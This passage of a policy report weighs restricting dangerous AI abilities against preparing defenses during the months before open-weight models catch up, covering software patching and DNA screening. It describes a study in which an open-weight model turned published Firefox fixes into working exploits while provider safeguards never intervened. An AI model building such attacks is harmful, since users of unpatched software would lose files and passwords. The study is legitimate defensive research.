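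Supporters of restricting hacking abilities can reply that even a few months' delay is useful. Glasswing's partners found their 10,000 flaws in about two months, and each flaw they repair before attackers get a similar model leaves one fewer to exploit. The most capable hosted models also keep improving, so there is usually a newer ability to restrict. Even after an open-weight model catches up, a hosted service can still close the accounts of careless criminals who don't download it.

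The reply is weaker for biology, where a short lead protects people less. Trusted access could still let vaccine researchers start earlier, but holding the ability back for longer would depend on open-weight developers removing it from their models too.

Each restriction should have a review date. Suppose a developer blocks a hacking skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. From then on, the block mostly inconveniences honest users, since a serious attacker can switch to the other model. The developer could then lift the block for everyone and keep the checks for newer abilities, but it would first need to test the open-weight model properly rather than rely on public benchmarks.

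## What can be done in the months before a dangerous ability spreads?

If open-weight models keep matching closed ones after about half a year, the people threatened by a new ability have roughly that long to prepare. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, as long as somebody finds the flaws early and users install the fixes. It is not enough time to develop a vaccine or to get every seller of synthetic DNA to check its orders, so work on those defenses has to start before any model has the dangerous ability.

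### The argument for preparing

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish adaptation from measures that control which abilities exist and who can use them. Adaptation means accepting that an ability will spread and changing the rest of society so that the ability does less damage. Climate policy similarly combines cutting emissions with building defenses against the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will matter more as costs fall, because governments would otherwise have to supervise ever smaller developers.

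Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff. The company can hide employees' contact details so that fewer attacks start. It can train staff and let very few people open sensitive files so that fewer attacks succeed. It can also keep some false documents on its servers so that a successful thief learns less. Bernardi and colleagues offer this as a way to generate ideas and make no claim about how well each measure works.

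In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited time between when a dangerous ability is clearly foreseen and when it becomes widely available. She thinks trying to block access forever would be both ineffective and oppressive. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, she says, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

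The buffer can be longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models. Suppose tests in January show that models are close to a dangerous ability, a closed model reaches it in July, and an open-weight model follows six months later. Defenders who acted on the January tests would have a year to prepare. Toner supports short delays in publishing weights. Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer, without withholding anything from users.

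Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available and call resilience the most neglected defense. Kapoor and Narayanan argue this more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They consider access restrictions brittle because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat them. They also point out that, for years, automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Although anyone could download those tools, they became mainly a defensive technology.

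That history is encouraging, but the new models can also write the attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier transitions caused harm too. When computer worms first spread, attackers briefly had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could take down leading websites. Toner worries that a buffer could be too short, or that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

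### From a warning to a working defense

| Step | Who has to act | What they lack today |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the ability in a frontier model | Developers and government testers | Biology tests that reliably predict what a novice could do in practice |
| Warn the people at risk | Developers and governments | Public rules on who gets a warning, and when |
| Estimate the time to spread | Testing institutes and research groups | The dates when developers first had the ability, and evidence on the newest abilities |
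| Strengthen defenses | Software makers, hospitals, DNA sellers, health ministries | Staff, money and often a full record of the software they run |
| Check the defenses | Outside testers and regulators | Figures on how many machines have a fix and how many DNA sellers catch a dangerous order |

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz propose that governments set up formal ways for leading developers to share such warnings. Warnings are hard to handle well because attackers can learn what to try from a detailed public one, and a private one reaches only the organizations somebody thought to include.

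The later steps depend on far more people than the early ones. A few companies can test their models, but thousands of hospitals and utilities have to replace old software. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is why American governments have neglected resilience. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas the president, acting alone, can restrict a few AI companies.

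### Hacking: enough time to find flaws, too little to install fixes

The British institute AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI put that lag at six to seven months.

Many organizations need much of that time to install fixes. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit. About 8% were still unfixed after a year. If a defender finds a flaw two months into a six-month lead and the software maker needs another month to repair it, users have three months to install the repair, and more than half would do so at the pace Verizon measured. A flaw found in the fifth month would still be unfixed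 on most machines when the open-weight model arrived.

A repair can also help attackers for a while, because software makers often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this in the Firefox browser. They gave it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. It built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 of computing each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A Firefox user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening the attacker's web page.

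An attacker starting from nothing would have to spend more than $1,000, since the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about as much. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed on October 27 after the researchers reported it. The results therefore apply more to Firefox that autumn than to browsers in general. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, although the researchers had presented it as a security exercise.

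The main lesson for defenders is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but a week is still much longer than 48 hours. Keeping source code secret may not help for long. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model turned 8 of them into complete attacks. Nobody has published a similar test of an open-weight model.

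Mozilla was one of the better-prepared defenders. It had worked with Anthropic in the spring to repair 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to index.vn's *Anthropic's Mythos AI patches 271 security vulnerabilities in Firefox*. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, saying "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Half a year later, a downloadable model could attack six consecutive Firefox releases. Holley may still be right in the long run, but users aren't protected until they receive the repairs. The developer jyn likewise writes in *a year to fix security* that deploying the fixes is the hard part that remains.

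The number of repairs is growing too. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organizations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Publishing a flaw protects people who install the fix but puts those who don't at greater risk.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, is less alarmed. He had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of serious flaws that became known as "Black October", Lambert (2026) conceded that "fine" understates the turbulence but largely stood by his view. He sees reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working. The evidence so far mostly supports him, because attackers have caused expensive trouble without bringing down public infrastructure. But GLM-5.3's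 weights had been public for only about two months when he wrote.

### Biology: defenses that take years

Checking DNA orders is the biological defense that most resembles a software fix. Researchers can buy made-to-order DNA online. A seller can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. Until recently, American sellers did this voluntarily.

On November 5, 2026, the United States issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen customers and orders. The policy will take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027 (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

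The policy has large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, benchtop machines that laboratories already own, or anything outside the United States. The standards agency NIST must implement it without enough dedicated money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says Congress could extend screening to everyone and that a suitable legal text already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign sellers will want to keep their American customers.

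Even supporters expect this to take years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, which could still leave almost a fifth without full screening. It also wants 90% of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily.

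The delay came despite warnings. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for this ability had already begun. The American screening policy came more than 20 months after OpenAI's statement. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no significant benefit to novices, so there may still be time, but nobody knows how much.

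Vaccines take even longer. The fastest Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorization, even with enormous budgets and a pandemic under way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan note that clinical trials usually take years, and ask whether governments could speed up drug testing without making it less safe. Toner suggests preparations that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, including stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) likewise treat prevention as one part of biological defense, alongside detecting an outbreak, tracing its source, and responding to it.

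### When the defense cannot be ready in time

| Defense | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Weekly browser update | Up to a week after the fix is ready |
| Half of organizations' fixes for flaws under attack | About 55 days |
| US DNA screening for federally funded researchers | 340 days |
| The first Covid-19 vaccines | About 11 months |
| Screening by more than 80% of DNA providers | Target date 2030 |

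A lag of about six months is long enough only for the measures in the first two rows. Software fixes are quick because one team can write the repair and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Vaccines need trials and factories, and DNA screening needs many competing companies and several governments to cooperate. A better model can speed up the scientific work, but it can't shorten the time it takes to see whether a vaccine is safe.

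Heim and Pilz therefore make an exception for "offense-dominant" abilities, which are inherently difficult to defend against even with a superior model. They want governments to watch for these abilities early and prepare ways to delay their spread substantially, including tighter control over compute. Governments can't recall published weights by limiting chips, so such a delay would depend mainly on developers withholding the weights.

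If training costs fall tenfold a year, a group with $1 million would have to wait about three years to match a training run that costs $1 billion today. Persuading every capable developer to withhold the weights could therefore extend a half-year lag to nearly three years, about as long as the DNA screening targets allow, but a single release would end the delay.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that governments would need licensing powers over open-weight models, and perhaps over paid services too, and would keep asking for more powers as models improved. They challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. One reasonable answer is to restrict only abilities that have no adequate defense, and to fund work on a defense alongside each restriction. If no defense is expected soon, a restriction still delays the danger, but it has no natural end date and becomes harder to enforce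 every year.

### Who is still undefended at the end

Kapoor and Narayanan consider systems such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies under-defended today. They want AI-assisted security tests and paid rewards for reporting flaws to reach these organizations as well as technology companies. Tools alone won't be enough, because people have to fix the flaws they find. Holley says very large companies are moving thousands of engineers onto repairs, while small software projects may not have the people to deal with everything AI finds.

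Organizations that are warned late have even less time to prepare. Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two weeks before it published the model's weights. A bank outside that group had to start preparing when anyone could already download the model. A health ministry in a poor country is also at a disadvantage if it first hears of a flaw when the fix comes out, and it may have only one or two people to install the fix.

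Defenses that require no effort from the people they protect would help these groups most. Automatic software updates are one example. A DNA seller that screens every order also protects people in countries that have no screening law. Vaccines have to be bought and delivered. Rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 doses, and many poor countries waited months longer for theirs.
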